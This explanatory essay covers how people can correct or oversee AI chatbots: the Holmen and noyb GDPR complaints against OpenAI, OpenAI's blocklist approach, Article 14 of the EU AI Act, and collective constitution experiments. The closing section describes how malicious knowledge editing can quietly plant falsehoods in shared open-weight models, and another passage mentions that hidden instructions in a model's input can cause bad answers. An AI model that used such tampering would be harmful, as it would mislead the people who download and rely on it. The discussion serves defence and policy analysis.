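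OpenAI had not looked systematically for errors of this kind in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when Canadian regulators began their investigation. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the company had tested the models' accuracy on subjects such as maths and history but had not assessed how accurate they generally were about individuals. OpenAI has since introduced tests for GPT-5 that include open-ended questions about people. The users who found stereotypes with TalkTuner provide some further support, though most were students or researchers.

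Holmen needed only an ordinary chat window to test the model. A tool that described the model's activations might have shown whether the model associated his name with crime even when its output did not mention crime, but he would have had no way to check that description. His case is therefore much better evidence for letting the public test models than for letting the public inspect their internal state.

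An internal display could help more when a person wants to contest how a system treats them. A single reply seldom shows that a chatbot assumed its user was poor or badly educated, but a dashboard that displays the assumption gives the user something specific to complain about. That complaint can be enough to justify an investigation by someone with better access to the model, even if the provider objects, perhaps correctly, that the probe behind the dashboard is wrong.

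### Limits of private controls

The provider usually decides what users can see and adjust. TalkTuner's designers chose the four attributes on its dashboard, and Goodfire chose which features to offer. A company could offer a slider for warmth while showing nothing about how its chatbot treats poorer users. Users could then change the chatbot's tone, but the slider would do little to help them detect or correct unfair treatment.

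Independent researchers can build a different display for an open-weight model. For a hosted chatbot, a regulator or a large customer could require the provider to show certain things. An outside body would then choose the controls but would still depend on the provider to connect them properly.

Private settings also don't change the answers other people get. Holmen could save a note that he has no criminal record, and ChatGPT might then describe him correctly in his own chats. But his neighbours could still read the false claim that he murdered his children, and almost all the harm to him comes from what other people read.

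Private corrections could still help everyone if the provider collects them. If a thousand people correct the same answer, the provider has a good reason to check it. But a thousand people could also coordinate to submit the same falsehood, so the number of matching corrections does not prove that they are right. Users would also have to agree to share corrections that may contain private information.

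Another risk is that people may accept a feeling of control in place of actual control. Karny and colleagues' personality chart, for example, may have made people trust their chatbots slightly more without helping them design better ones. Someone who is content with a slider may also be less likely to ask for a say in how the provider trains the model.

People are not always fooled about how much control they have, though. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a system whose drone crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one, so they apparently noticed their lack of power. Users would probably find this harder to notice with a slider that changes an answer's tone but not its substance, because moving it does change something. Showing the answers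 before and after a change, and stating clearly who else the change affects, would make the limits easier to recognise.

### The right to have false personal data corrected

European law lets people demand a correction that reaches beyond their own chats. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can complain about companies that hold incorrect data on them and force those companies to correct it (Fortune, 2024). Article 5(1)(d) requires the organisation that controls personal data to ensure that the data is accurate, but it doesn't require the organisation to let people inspect or edit a model themselves.

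noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, has used these rules in two complaints against OpenAI. It filed the first in Austria in April 2024, after ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Schrems confirmed to Fortune that he was the person concerned. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), noyb said that OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date because correcting it was not possible. The complaint asked the authority to investigate how OpenAI processes personal data and what it does to keep its models' answers accurate.

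The case then moved slowly between authorities. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records that the Austrian authority tried conciliation in May 2024 and decided in September that it was not solely responsible for the matter. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The log still listed the case as pending in late 2025.

The second complaint, noyb's *Complaint* (2025), concerns Holmen. noyb filed it with the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025, alleging that OpenAI broke the accuracy rule. It wants the authority to make OpenAI delete the false story about Holmen and fine-tune the model so that it stops giving inaccurate answers. The fine-tuning request is closer to knowledge editing than the deletion request, because fine-tuning changes the weights and could affect everyone's answers. The Irish regulator now leads this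 case too, which was still pending in late 2026.

OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved by adding online search, according to a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. noyb does not consider the matter resolved, because users cannot tell whether the false information is still in the model. Holmen can ask ChatGPT about himself again, but a correct answer found through a web search does not show what the model would write without searching.

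The regulator may have to decide whether a false statement counts as personal data before deciding whether it breaks the accuracy rule. Jansen and Meyerdierks (2026) say in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT presented the story about Holmen as fact and combined it with his full name and true details of his life, so the story seems likely to count as personal data.

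### How OpenAI handles requests for correction

According to the Canadian investigation, when someone asks OpenAI for a correction, the company first checks that the information relates to that person and that the model produced the false statement. It then decides what to do case by case. If technical difficulties prevent a correction, it adds the person's verified information to a blocklist, which keeps that information out of ChatGPT's answers. It can also prompt the model to search the web when someone asks about that person.

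OpenAI told the regulators that it cannot yet "untrain" a model to stop it from using particular personal information. It explained that training repeatedly adjusts billions of weights and that the model does not store copies of its training data. Filters and searches avoid the side effects of knowledge editing, but the old association may remain in the weights.

A blocklist can stop a false statement but doesn't replace it with a true one. That might be enough for Holmen, who wants the murder story to disappear, but someone whose birth date ChatGPT gets wrong may want it to give the right one. OpenAI says it can now block individual details about a public figure without blocking everything about them. It therefore has to make the first decision about how to weigh the person's privacy against the public's interest in the information.

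The regulators accepted that the blocklist was a pragmatic solution but found that it leaves gaps, especially when OpenAI cannot verify that information belongs to the person asking. Someone with a common name may struggle to prove this. The federal commissioner considered the complaints well founded and conditionally resolved, because OpenAI had made or promised changes. OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings. The investigation applied Canadian law, so it does not determine how Ireland will decide the noyb cases.

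People also have trouble finding out what a company used to train a model. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a complaint from a person in the Netherlands who had asked OpenAI for a copy of their data. The company said it had no index of everything about a particular person in its training data. It could search for something specific, such as an email address, but did not find this person's. It also promised to filter their verified data from future training. The regulator treated the complaint as resolved after the person did not reply to its last message.

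Even a complete index would show only the text the model was trained on. Holmen could not have found the murder story there, because the model made it up. People can find errors like that only by questioning the model.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives a different group of people the power to intervene. Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, and ordinary conversations with a chatbot generally fall outside it. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this work must be able to:

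- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring it safely to a halt

Article 26(2), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These people need not be machine-learning specialists, but they are not simply members of the public.

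Suppose a city used a high-risk system to decide who qualifies for housing support. Article 14 would help a trained employee overrule a bad decision, but it would give the affected tenant no controls, and it would not give either of them a right to edit the model. The law mentions "interpretation tools" as one way to understand outputs, so a provider could include a display of internal state, but the law does not specifically require one.

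Sterz and colleagues compared their conditions with the text that the European Parliament had approved before the law's final adoption. They found that it covered causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but contained little about fitting intentions. They also pointed out that the list mentions a system's output but not its input, which is still true of the current text. This omission is significant for a system built on a language model, because hidden instructions or an outdated document in the input can cause a bad answer even if the model is working normally.

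None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

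| | GDPR | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The organisation that controls the personal data | The provider, while Article 26 adds duties for the deployer |
| Who can use it | The person the data is about | People assigned to oversee the system |
| What they can obtain | Correction of inaccurate personal data | The means to monitor, overrule and stop the system |
| When it applies | Now | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |

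### When a group shares a model

A correction that applies to everyone also requires a way to settle disagreements. If the library's members disagree about who started a riot in 1921, a shared edit will impose one answer on all of them. Giving each member a slider would avoid the argument, but each person would then get the version they prefer from the chatbot.

Public bodies routinely settle similar disputes through elected boards, courts and appeals. A library could publish each proposed edit, invite objections and let a committee decide. This would be slower than dragging a control on a screen, but it would give the losing side a record of the decision and a way to reopen it. The committee could also choose a less drastic change, such as having the chatbot describe both accounts and name their sources.

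Groups have already influenced models without access to their internal state. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which they asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote and identifies statements with support across those groups. The organisers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a written list of principles, and trained a model to follow it.

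About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The model trained on it did about as well on tests of language and maths as one trained on Anthropic's version, and showed less social bias. The votes had a measurable effect on a model, which a private setting cannot have. But the organisers framed the question, removed some statements, merged others and turned the result into training data. Anthropic was also not obliged to use the constitution in its products.

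OpenAI tried something similar in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people from different countries to judge possible answers to sensitive questions, then compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It changed some passages where people disagreed with the document. In both projects, the public had some influence, but the company decided which changes to make.

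These methods suit questions about how a chatbot should behave, such as how it should discuss politics. They are a poor way to decide whether Holmen has a criminal record, because a majority can be wrong about a fact. To settle a factual question, a group needs evidence and someone qualified to assess it.

An open editing system would also attract people who want to insert falsehoods. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that interface designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests or ill intentions. Youssef and colleagues argued in 2025 that knowledge editing already poses serious safety risks because it takes little computing power, is widely available and is hard to notice. A malicious person can change selected facts in an open-weight model and share it, and people who download it may have no reason to suspect the change. Ordinary tests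 could miss it if the rest of the model works normally.

A simpler interface would let more people tamper with models, although existing software already makes this fairly easy for people with technical skills. Youssef and colleagues call for models that are harder to tamper with and better security where people share them. For a shared public model, the library's slower procedure would also help, because it would give each edit a named author and a reviewer, and keep a copy of the earlier weights. People who download a model from elsewhere can compare its digital fingerprint with the one its developer published. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since its release, but the model's answers may still be false.
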